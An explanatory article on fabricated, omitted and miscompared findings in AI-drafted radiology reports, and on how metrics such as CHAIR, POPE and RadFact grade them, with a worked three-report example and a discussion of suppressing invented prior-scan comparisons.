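# Fabricated and omitted findings in AI-written radiology reports, and how clinicians grade them

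## What a radiology report contains and how a generated one can fail

A radiology report is the written interpretation of a medical scan, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in imaging, writes it for the clinician who ordered the scan. AI systems can now draft these reports directly from the image, which could help with a growing workload. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, note that between 2003 and 2016 the use of non-invasive imaging grew by 85% among Americans on Medicare, while the number of practising radiologists grew by 13%. But the drafts contain errors, which are hard to spot because the text reads like a radiologist's. Researchers have built many ways to find and count these errors, but they disagree on what counts as an error and on how much more a missed emergency should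 weigh than an invented finding of mild arthritis.

### Who reads a report, and which part of it

The main reader of a radiology report is the clinician who ordered the exam. Many patients can also read their reports online, sometimes before their doctor does, according to the patient guide *All About Your Radiology Report*. A companion guide, *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, lists the usual parts: the type of exam, the reason for it, any earlier scans for comparison, the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings section describes each area of the body in turn. For a healthy chest, it notes clear lungs with no air or fluid around them, a normal heart outline and unremarkable bones. The impression contains the most important findings, their likely causes and recommended next steps.

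Doctors do not read every section of a report with equal care. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed French physicians about CT and MRI reports and received 1,253 responses. Of the respondents, 81% always read the conclusion (the counterpart of the impression), while 37.5% always read the findings. The survey also found that 55.7% copy the conclusion word for word into the patient's record, and 14.8% treat a preliminary report, which no senior radiologist has yet approved, as final. The response rate was 7.4%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a mistake in the impression will probably reach more doctors and patient records than the same mistake in the findings.

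A report also has to include pertinent negatives, which are statements that something relevant to the question behind the scan is absent. If a clinician orders a CT because she suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung, then "no pulmonary embolism" may be the most important line in the report. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, radiologists should answer any specific clinical question or explain what prevents an answer. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking generated reports against radiologists' own, accordingly counts pertinent negatives as findings. It defines a finding as any single observation that can have a clinical consequence, so "no pneumothorax" qualifies as much as "small left pleural effusion". Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is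 a critical error if the clinician was looking for a clot, while leaving out an absence nobody asked about is routine.

Readers disagree about what it means when a report doesn't mention an organ. According to the chest X-ray guide for patients, it usually means the radiologist looked and found no problem. But in *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, a 2019 survey in rural medicine, 63% of clinicians and 43% of radiologists agreed that an unmentioned body part is one the radiologist has not looked at closely (the difference between the groups was not statistically significant). Anyone comparing two reports therefore has to decide how to interpret an omission in either one.

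### How a model writes a report, and what goes wrong

Most systems that draft reports join two neural networks, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the scan into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches so that the numbers for one region reflect its surroundings. The language model then writes the report one word or word fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word based on the encoder's numbers and the words already written. As Tran and colleagues describe, developers train such systems on scans paired with radiologists' reports, about 300,000 pairs for MIMIC-CXR, the public chest X-ray collection used in much of this research. Training makes the radiologist's actual next word more likely, but it does not ensure that any given sentence depends on the image, a property researchers call grounding.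 If a phrase is common enough in the training reports, the model can assign it a high probability based on the text alone.

The resulting errors fall into a few types. A *fabricated finding* is an abnormality in the draft that the chosen standard of truth (the radiologist's report, the image or a later scan) does not support. An *omission* is a finding in the standard that the draft leaves out. An *attribute error* gives a real finding the wrong side, size, severity or cause. Even a one-word error, such as "left" for "right", could lead a clinician to put a chest tube into the healthy side.

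A *false comparison* claims a change, or the absence of one, since an earlier scan that the model never had. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) includes an example in which a trained model described a small right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) as "unchanged" when no prior study was available. To a clinician, "unchanged" suggests that the fluid is already known and is not getting worse, which is a reason not to act on it.

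*Wrong certainty* is the last type. A radiologist may write that a shadow could represent pneumonia, and the draft states that it is pneumonia. The draft may also hedge where the radiologist was sure. Corbière and colleagues include both certainty and comparison in the ten attributes they check for each finding.

Other researchers classify errors differently. GREEN, an automated metric, uses six error categories, while *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses eight. Wang and Li asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and several much smaller open ones, three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays and counted 44,888 errors in the answers. Fabrications made up 50.3% and omissions 30.2%, though for GPT-5.1 they counted only those two types. The models most often invented common findings such as pleural effusion. They tended to miss rarer ones such as pneumothorax (air around the lung), which had an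 omission rate of 71.2%. That rate is a rough guide at best, because it is based on only 21 X-rays with a confirmed pneumothorax and combines full descriptions with answers to narrower questions. Still, one would expect a system that relies on how often phrases occur in its training text to invent common findings and miss rare ones.

### Four meanings of "hallucination"

Most papers call at least some of these errors hallucinations. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions of the term. Papers on written reports use it in at least four senses.

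"Fabricated" often means *absent from the reference report*, the radiologist's report that serves as the answer key. This is the easiest sense to measure because software can compare the two reports without anyone looking at the scan. It is also easy to confuse with the stronger claim that a finding is absent from the image. Wang and Li introduce fabrications as findings absent from the image, but they score them against labels that a program extracted from the radiologist's report. If the radiologist saw a trace of fluid but chose not to mention it, this method would count a model's mention of the fluid as a fabrication.

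In the stronger sense, a hallucination is content that is not visible in the image. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, define it as clinical content that the image contradicts or does not adequately support. To detect it, they take each phrase of a draft report, find the image region it seems to refer to, alter that region, and have the same model write a new report. If the phrase appears again, it may never have depended on that part of the image. They treat this as one clue among several, because a correct negative statement can also reappear.

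Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, use "hallucination" to mean content that cannot be derived from the input. Their models received a single frontal X-ray, so references to a side view, the patient's history or an earlier scan counted as hallucinations. An invented abnormality did not. For one patient, one model reported a pneumothorax that was not there, and another wrote comparisons with a scan it had never received. Lim and colleagues marked the pneumothorax as a false positive and only the comparisons as hallucination.

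Finally, a model may *describe an image it was never given*. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination because the whole premise of the answer is false.

Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination can depend on which sense of the word is used. Suppose a draft contains "small right pleural effusion, unchanged", and the patient does have the effusion but has never had a scan before. The sentence passes against the labels of Wang and Li because the effusion is in the report. Zou and colleagues exclude content that the image alone cannot settle, so they would not assess "unchanged". Lim and colleagues would call it a hallucination. An invented pneumothorax would fail against Wang and Li's labels, but Lim and colleagues would not call it a hallucination.

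Researchers also disagree about whether omissions count as hallucinations. Wang and Li include them, as does *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review by Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), but Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude them. A published hallucination rate therefore means very little unless the reader knows which errors the researchers counted and what they checked them against.

### The trouble with using the radiologist's report as the answer key

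Radiologists write reports to guide care, and listing everything visible in the image would get in the way. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist reviewed 40 chest X-rays and found many visible findings that the reports left out, including pleural effusions, emphysema, calcium in the aorta, degenerating bones, tubes and surgical clips. Most were ordinary signs of age or routine devices, but some were clinically relevant. These were the last X-rays before patients left hospital, and the original radiologists may have seen no need to repeat what earlier reports covered. Although the sample was small and had only one reviewer, it shows how a model graded against the original report could lose marks for correctly describing findings that the report left out.

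Radiologists also make mistakes. In a study by Lim and colleagues, three chest specialists graded reports without knowing who or what had written them, and 13.9% of their grades for the human reports recorded an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. Radiologists also often have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history or last month's scan, so a reference report can contain statements that no system could produce from the image alone.

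Software that converts reports into labels before comparing them adds its own errors. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) re-examined his own small study, which had claimed that a particular prompt reduced hallucinations. He found, among several other faults, that he had measured only the disagreement between automatically extracted labels and labels derived from the radiologist's report. He withdrew the claim and renamed the measure "automated report-label discordance", a term that also accurately describes many published hallucination rates.

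The alternatives to grading against a reference report also have drawbacks. Radiologists can check each statement against the image, but this is slow and they disagree with one another. A same-day CT, which Lim and colleagues used for part of their study, shows far more than an X-ray, so grading against it can penalize a draft for omitting a finding that wasn't visible on the X-ray the model received. Most of the field still uses the reference report. This is defensible for comparing systems on the same cases, as long as nobody treats a statement missing from the reference report as proof that the model made it up.

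### Kendall's tau

An automated metric also needs checking, usually by testing whether it ranks reports the way radiologists do. Kendall's tau measures this agreement. It is the number of pairs of reports where the metric and the radiologist agree on which is worse, minus the number where they disagree, divided by the total number of possible pairs. Tau runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (opposite order).

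Suppose a radiologist finds 0, 1, 3 and 4 errors in four reports, and a metric counts 1, 3, 2 and 6 in the same four. Four reports make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, because the metric reverses the order of the second and third reports. Tau is (5 - 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Because error counts often tie, most of this literature uses tau-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for tied pairs. If the metric had counted 2 errors in both the second and third reports, there would be five agreements, no disagreements and one tie, and tau-b would be 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

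Tau only looks at order. A metric that counted ten times too many errors in every report would still score a perfect 1.

### One patient, three drafts

An invented case helps show how the measures differ. A 75-year-old has a chest X-ray with three findings, and the radiologist's report lists all three.

The first is a tension pneumothorax on the right. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. In a tension pneumothorax, air keeps entering and cannot escape, so pressure builds until it pushes the heart aside and obstructs the blood returning to it. The patient can die within minutes unless someone lets the air out with a needle or a tube. The second is a moderate pleural effusion on the left, a collection of fluid between the lung and the chest wall, which needs investigation and perhaps drainage. The third is calcification of the aorta, the main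 artery leaving the heart. This is a buildup of calcium in the artery's wall and is common with age.

Report A lists all three findings and adds three fabricated ones: degenerative spine changes (wear in the discs and joints of the back), a tortuous aorta (lengthened and winding), and a cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck, present from birth and usually harmless). Report B lists the effusion and the calcified aorta but omits the pneumothorax, and it contains no fabricated findings. Report C is a normal template, a fixed text describing everything as normal, which a computer can paste in without any image.

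| Finding | In the patient | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension pneumothorax, right | yes | stated | left out | denied |
| Moderate pleural effusion, left | yes | stated | stated | denied |
| Calcified aorta | yes | stated | stated | left out |
| Degenerative spine changes | no | invented | – | – |
| Tortuous aorta | no | invented | – | – |
| Cervical rib | no | invented | – | – |

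Report A has more mistakes than Report B, but it includes the finding that could kill the patient. A radiologist who checks Report A has to delete three lines. If nobody checks it, the likely result is a pointless note in the record or an unneeded scan of the neck. (A real 75-year-old might well have a worn spine that the radiologist didn't mention, but in this example the image shows a normal spine.)

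Report B omits a pneumothorax on the right, which could be dangerous. Corbière and colleagues use tension pneumothorax as their example of an immediately life-threatening finding, and the American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax among the findings that may call for contacting the clinician immediately, outside the normal channels. Doctors learn to recognise the tension form at the bedside without waiting for an X-ray, so a good clinician might catch it anyway. But Report B makes that harder because the fluid it reports on the left would explain the patient's shortness of breath. Someone may start draining the left side while the right lung stays collapsed.

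Report C is just as wrong about the pneumothorax, and a clinician who believed it could do the same harm. But it is easier to doubt, because a report of normal findings doesn't fit a patient who is struggling to breathe. Report B reads as if someone had studied the image. Every statement in it is true, so a check that examines only what a draft asserts will find nothing to correct.

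## CHAIR, POPE and RadFact: counting every unsupported statement alike

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which measures how many of the objects named in a caption of an everyday photograph are missing from the picture. CHAIR and POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, are the two standard hallucination measures for general image-and-text models. Both count every error equally, whatever it might lead to. RadFact, a measure built for radiology, applies the same counting to whole reports and also counts omissions.

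### CHAIR

CHAIR has one version for objects and one for captions:

CHAIR (objects) = objects mentioned but absent from the image / all objects mentioned

CHAIR (captions) = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

One caption in the 2018 paper describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. The photograph shows the woman and the phone but no bench. The object version of CHAIR gives 1/3, and the other version counts the caption as hallucinated.

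To compute this, software has to identify the objects named in the caption and those in the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues used only the 80 kinds of object that people had labelled in MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Their program turns each word of the caption into the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears either in the labels or in captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Both sources are needed because people who write captions leave out much of what they see, and the labels are narrow, covering dining tables but not coffee tables. With only one source, the program would count objects that are really there as invented. Using a radiologist's report as the answer key causes the same problem.

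CHAIR deliberately ignores omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that a caption is a summary, and nobody expects it to list everything in the scene. They also cite earlier work in which human judges cared more about correctness than detail. They accept that missing an important object is also a failure, and suggest that others build measures for it. Their case for ignoring omissions doesn't carry over to radiology reports, which are also selective, because a reader may assume there is no pneumothorax if the report doesn't mention one.

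Because only assertions count, a model can improve its score by writing less. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models two instructions with nearly the same meaning. When asked for "a short caption", the open model LLaVA wrote 64 words on average, and 32.7% of its captions mentioned an object absent from the image. When asked for "a brief description", it wrote 91 words on average, and the rate rose to 62.7%. The models' ranking also changed. LLaVA had a slightly lower object rate (the share of mentioned objects that were absent) than MultiModal-GPT under the first instruction (10.5% against 11.1%) and a slightly higher one under the second (18.8% against 18.2%). InstructBLIP, whose captions were about eight words long, scored best.

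A lower CHAIR rate could simply mean that a model has become terse, so some researchers now also check how much its captions cover. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions, beside the CHAIR rates. In *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a way to reduce hallucination without retraining. It lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 51.0% to 33.4%. They then checked on a separate benchmark that the descriptions had stayed about as long (90 words against 91) and still covered as many real objects.

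Comparing CHAIR rates from different papers is risky because they may limit descriptions to different lengths. Hu and colleagues cut descriptions off at 128 tokens (words or word fragments), while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows 512.

### POPE and its labels

Li and colleagues responded to CHAIR's instability by replacing the caption with questions. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Scoring no longer requires parsing free text or depends on the length of the answer. The most common version uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

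POPE's difficulty depends on how the absent objects are chosen, and it has three settings. In the random setting, questions can be about any absent object. In the popular setting, they are about the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection. In the adversarial setting, they are about the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph, such as a keyboard when the photograph shows a mouse. Li and colleagues chose these settings after finding that, in the four models they examined, roughly half of the invented objects in each image belonged to the ten most frequent kinds in MSCOCO. Wang and Li's models similarly leaned towards common findings.

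The usual scores are accuracy and F1. *Precision* is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, *recall* is the share of the objects present for which it answers yes, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 can overrate a model that always answers yes. Such a model gets half the questions right, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, but its F1 is 0.67. LLaVA came close to this in 2023, when it answered yes to 95% of the questions in the random setting and had an F1 of 0.69.

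POPE also inherits the mistakes of MSCOCO's labellers. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs by consensus. Of the questions officially answered "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the labellers had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli. Of the questions officially answered "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because the labellers had missed something small, such as a person behind glass. Neuhaus and Hein removed the ambiguous questions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

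The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. InternVL2.5-26B answers yes more readily, so the wrong yes labels had probably raised its score. In the random setting, the number of invented objects nearly doubled for most models, so about half of them had gone uncounted because of label errors.

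Label errors can also make a good model look worse than it is. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that sometimes answers after a single look at the image. By the original POPE labels, 234 of those quick answers were wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 belonged to questions too ambiguous to keep, and 56 were still wrong. When models are this accurate, much of the error that the original benchmark reports comes from faulty labels.

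Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, argue that POPE is becoming outdated for a different reason: its absent objects are too easy to reject. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to pick the absent objects that seem most plausible in each photograph. They also paired real objects with false descriptions, such as the wrong colour, which resembles what radiology calls an attribute error. These harder questions lowered precision by 9% to 23%, depending on the model tested.

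POPE is still widely used. Hu and colleagues use both it and CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it to test a hallucination detector. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) evaluate on a larger version with 27,000 questions from three image collections. They use the corrected labels for the MSCOCO part but had no corrected labels for the other two.

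POPE does not test free text. A model that correctly answers "no" when asked about a chair may still put a chair into a description it writes unprompted, and POPE's questions don't cover the things the model would have invented on its own. Neither POPE nor CHAIR accounts for the consequences of an error. Both count an invented pedestrian the same as an invented piece of broccoli, even though Li and colleagues give self-driving cars as a reason to worry about hallucination.

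### RadFact

CHAIR would not work on radiology reports without major changes. It depends on a fixed list of objects, and a search for "pneumothorax" would also match "no pneumothorax". A metric for reports needs to assess each statement as a whole, including its negations and details. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) therefore built RadFact, which uses a large language model to judge whether one report supports the statements in another.

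Microsoft developed RadFact to evaluate MAIRA-2, its chest X-ray model and one of the models that Lim and colleagues later asked radiologists to grade. MAIRA-2 writes a report as a list of sentences, each about at most one finding. Where it makes sense, it follows a sentence with the corners of one or more boxes that mark the finding on the image. A statement such as "no pneumothorax" needs no box. The boxes are meant to help a radiologist check a finding such as "small left effusion" faster.

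RadFact compares such a list with the radiologist's report in three steps.

First, a language model splits any prose report into sentences that each state one finding. "No lobar consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax is detected" becomes three sentences, one for each absent finding. The model is also instructed to drop speculation and interpretation. When Bannur and colleagues compared reports before and after the split, more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia had disappeared, because radiologists usually mention it as a possible explanation for a shadow. RadFact could therefore miss a draft's change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" if the split removes the diagnosis from both the draft and the reference report.

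Second, an LLM judge compares one sentence from the draft with all the sentences of the radiologist's report and decides whether the report *entails* the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the report is. The judge must list the supporting sentences before giving its verdict. "Bilateral pleural effusions" entails "left pleural effusion", but it takes both a left and a right effusion to entail "bilateral". If the sentence could be either true or false given the radiologist's report, the verdict is "not entailed". In one worked example from the judge's instructions, a statement about degenerative changes in the spine fails because the radiologist's report doesn't mention the spine.

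Third, the same judge runs in the opposite direction and checks each of the radiologist's sentences against the draft. This produces two scores:

- *Logical precision* is the share of the draft's sentences that the radiologist's report entails. Fabricated findings lower it.
- *Logical recall* is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the draft entails. Omissions lower it.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, as with POPE. An attribute error usually counts twice. If a draft describes a right effusion and the reference report describes a left one, the right effusion counts as unsupported and the left effusion counts as omitted.

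When a draft includes boxes, RadFact also checks where they are. A sentence's boxes pass if at least half of their area lies inside the boxes of the sentences that support it. *Grounding precision* is the share of the draft's logically correct boxed sentences that pass. *Spatial precision* is the share of all its boxed sentences that are both logically correct and pass, so a box attached to a false statement lowers the score. Suppose Report A came with a box for each of its six findings, and the boxes for the pneumothorax and the effusion were in the right place but the one for the aorta was too low. Its grounding precision would be 2/3 and its spatial precision 2/6. The recall versions start from the radiologist's boxes and test whether at least half of their area lies inside the draft's. A box around the entire chest would always pass the recall test and usually fail the precision test.

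### How well RadFact works, and what it found

Bannur and colleagues compared two models as the judge. Llama 3 70B, an open model, got 92.0% of single verdicts right, while GPT-4 got 93.2% but was slower. They chose Llama 3. Each report needs six or seven verdicts on average, so if errors were independent, about four in ten reports would have at least one wrong verdict. These errors matter little when averaging over thousands of reports, but they matter a good deal when judging whether a particular draft is safe.

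Bannur and colleagues also compared RadFact's F1 with ReXVal, a dataset in which radiologists counted the errors in generated reports. Kendall's tau was 0.59 for all errors and 0.62 for clinically significant ones (ignoring the sign, since a high F1 should go with few errors). The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so these results don't show that RadFact tracks serious errors any better than errors in general. CheXprompt, which prompts a language model to count errors directly, agreed with the radiologists more closely. Bannur and colleagues attribute this to CheXprompt's use of ReXVal's six fixed error types, which RadFact doesn't follow.

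On the public MIMIC-CXR test set, MAIRA-2 had a logical precision of 52.9% and a recall of 48.2%. Its predecessor, MAIRA-1, had 48.3% and 47.2%. On IU-Xray, which MAIRA-2 was not trained on, its precision was 71.4% and its recall 67.6%. On GR-Bench, a private set of American reports with bounding boxes, its precision was 74.1% and its recall 72.8%.

On GR-Bench, grounding precision was 68.8% and grounding recall 90.6%, as one would expect if the model draws its boxes too large. Spatial precision was only 33.5%, which Bannur and colleagues attribute to boxes on incorrect sentences. A box therefore makes a draft easier to check but is poor evidence that the finding exists.

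RadFact measures precision against the radiologist's report, so a precision of 52.9% doesn't mean that nearly half of MAIRA-2's sentences are false. A chest radiologist reviewed 20 of the model's GR-Bench reports and accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without changes, compared with RadFact's 74% for the full test set. This was a small check, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if RadFact is strict. Of the radiologist's 25 corrections, 15 added something the model had left out, and 23 had minor clinical implications or none. The other two corrected significant omissions, which RadFact can't distinguish from minor ones.

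Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact doesn't separate more significant errors from less significant ones, and that it penalises partial errors in full. A draft that correctly reports a pneumothorax but doesn't mention that it has improved loses as much credit as one that misses the pneumothorax. Researchers still use the measure. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, MAIRA-X, beats MAIRA-2 on RadFact's F1 and other scores, although Sharma and colleagues treat radiologists' judgement as their main clinical evidence.

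### Scoring the three drafts

Report A has three real findings and three invented ones, Report B misses only the tension pneumothorax, and Report C is the normal template. The table below shows the measures for each report if we count each abnormality as an object, or as a sentence. For the accuracy row, we score each report as answers to six POPE-style questions, one for each finding in the earlier table.

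| Measure (abnormal findings only) | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-style rate (lower is better) | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0/2 = 0 | nothing fabricated (0/0) |
| POPE-style accuracy | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Logical precision | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 | undefined (0/0) |
| Logical recall | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0/3 = 0 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |

B scores better than A in every row except recall, although B is the more dangerous of the two. The CHAIR-style rate cannot reflect B's omission. F1 counts it as one error, against three for A. POPE-style accuracy gives A the same score as C, the template, because A amounts to answering yes to everything and C to answering no.

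Report C mentions no abnormality, so it fabricates nothing and would pass a check for fabrication alone. Its omissions show up in recall here, but only because the table leaves out normal statements. RadFact itself counts those too. Suppose the radiologist had also written four normal statements, such as "no rib fracture", and all three drafts contained them. Four of C's six sentences would then be correct, and the other two would wrongly deny the pneumothorax and the effusion. C would cover four of the radiologist's seven statements, so its F1 would be 0.62, even though it was written without looking at the image. A would score 0.82 and B 0.92.

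### The case for counting every error alike

A good argument for equal counting is that nobody has to decide how much each error matters. Weighting errors differently requires someone to decide how many invented cervical ribs equal one missed pneumothorax, and doctors will disagree. The answer also depends on the patient. A cervical rib is usually harmless, but it can press on the nerves and blood vessels of the arm. If a doctor ordered the X-ray because of a numb hand, an invented cervical rib could send the patient to a surgeon. A developer who chooses the weights can also pick ones that favour their own model. With equal counting, the remaining disputes are about whether a statement is supported.

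Another argument is that even a harmless invention can reveal something about the model. To find out where invented objects come from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two helper models, one to predict objects from the image alone and the other to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioning model described a plate of food with broccoli "and a fork" where there was no fork. The image helper predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text helper's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Rohrbach and colleagues then compared several stripped-down versions of one captioning model. The versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the text helper's, and those that hallucinated less made errors more like the image helper's.

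One invented object can also lead to another. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked a model from naming absent objects, the words after the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time, and they saw cases where an invented cat led to an invented chair.

On this view, Report A's worn spine casts doubt on the rest of the report. If the model wrote it because 75-year-olds usually have one, it may also have written "pneumothorax" without relying on the image, and been right by luck. A developer choosing between two versions of a model has good reason to count such errors in full, because the same tendency may produce a more dangerous error in the next patient's report.

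I find this convincing only up to a point.

The evidence compares whole captioning models from 2018, so it doesn't establish the cause of any single error. A model might report a worn spine in a 75-year-old because of patterns in its training text, but a cervical rib is rare, so a model that reports one has more likely misread a real shadow. Many invented findings suggest that a model relies on those patterns, but their absence doesn't suggest that it reads the image, as Report C shows.

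Counting every finding equally also involves a judgment about stakes, because it gives each finding the same weight. If Report B had included the tension pneumothorax and left out the calcified aorta instead, it would have been a very good report, but its precision, recall and F1 would still have been 1.00, 0.67 and 0.80.

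## Statements about scans the model was never shown

Report A gets full credit for the tension pneumothorax even if the model was right by luck. Researchers test whether a statement depends on the image by removing or replacing part of the model's input and checking whether the text changes. False comparisons with an earlier scan don't need this test, because the model never received that scan.

### Invented earlier scans

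Radiologists compare a new X-ray with older ones whenever they can, so their reports often contain phrases like "unchanged from prior". *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 words that usually signal a comparison and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. The true share of reports that make comparisons is somewhat lower, because "change" also appears in phrases such as "emphysematous changes". A model that is given only one X-ray at a time is still trained to predict these comparison phrases, so it learns to write them whether or not an earlier scan exists.

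An invented comparison can also take the place of useful information. "Heart size is stable" doesn't tell the clinician whether the heart is enlarged.

Ramesh and colleagues tried to stop models from mentioning earlier exams by editing the training reports. They built one program that flagged sentences that did so and had GPT-3 rewrite them, and another that deleted the words referring to earlier exams. Deletion was cheaper and came closer to human editing, so they used it on all 226,759 reports. The number of comparison words fell from 259,376 to 82,074. Deletion left some sentences incomplete, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours".

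Ramesh and colleagues then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that picks existing reports or sentences to match the X-ray instead of composing text. Its best score for similarity to comparison-free reference reports rose only slightly, from 0.229 to 0.235. They describe far fewer invented comparisons in the output but don't count them. A drop would be expected, since the system can only reuse existing sentences and the comparison phrases had been removed from those.

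Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, worked on a model that composes its own text. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 training reports line by line to remove comparisons with earlier exams. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted lines that contained only a comparison, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". This gave them two reports for the same X-ray, the original and an edited version with fewer comparisons.

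Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour one response in such a pair over the other. For each report, it computes a gain, which is how much the log-probability of the report has risen since training began. It then minimises

loss = -log σ(β × (gain of edited report - gain of original report))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start both gains are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the edited report gains 5 and the original loses 5, σ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports would only make those more likely. DPO also makes the originals less likely.

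But most lines in an original report are correct and appear in both versions. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried giving these shared lines full, half or no weight. They counted comparisons with a keyword search, and a radiologist or trainee radiologist checked each model's reports for 33 patients.

| Model | Lines citing an earlier exam, per report | Reports with at least one | Reports with a clinically significant error (33 patients) |
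|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| DPO, shared lines at full weight | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| DPO, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| DPO, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely reduced comparisons with earlier scans, but this was not a clean test of editing the data, because GPT-4 had left about 40% of the comparisons in the edited reports. The version of DPO that removed the most comparisons also had the most reports with a significant error, 28 of 33 against 21 before fine-tuning. Banerjee and colleagues call this a slight loss of accuracy. With so few patients, the increase could be partly chance, but I would still prefer the full-weight version, which cut the comparisons to less than a third with no visible loss of accuracy.

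Models still write comparisons with earlier scans they were never shown. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested generated reports on 22 chest exams from a hospital in Dalian, China. In an exploratory review, clinicians found unsupported comparisons in 8 of the 22 cases. In a separate review of the same exams, two physicians found them in 20 of the 22 reports from a baseline model and 9 of the 22 from a new model. The reviews used different procedures and neither was a formal blinded study, so the plausible range for the rate is wide. Even with the new model, 20 of the 22 reports contained something wrong or unsupported.

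### Supplying the real earlier scan

An obvious drawback of suppressing comparisons is that clinicians want them. They may order an X-ray to see whether an effusion has grown since last week. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that a model trained on reports without comparisons cannot make a valid one even when given the earlier scan (*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*).

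Their alternative adjusts the model's internal numbers as it writes, without retraining it. They first compare these numbers across pairs of reports, one that mentions the past and one that doesn't. From the differences they extract a direction that represents "comparison with the past", trying to keep it separate from the medical findings. They then push the model's internal numbers away from that direction. On MIMIC-CXR this modestly lowered a classifier's score for invented comparisons, from 0.237 to 0.189, and agreement with the diagnostic labels improved. A hospital could switch the adjustment off whenever an earlier scan is available.

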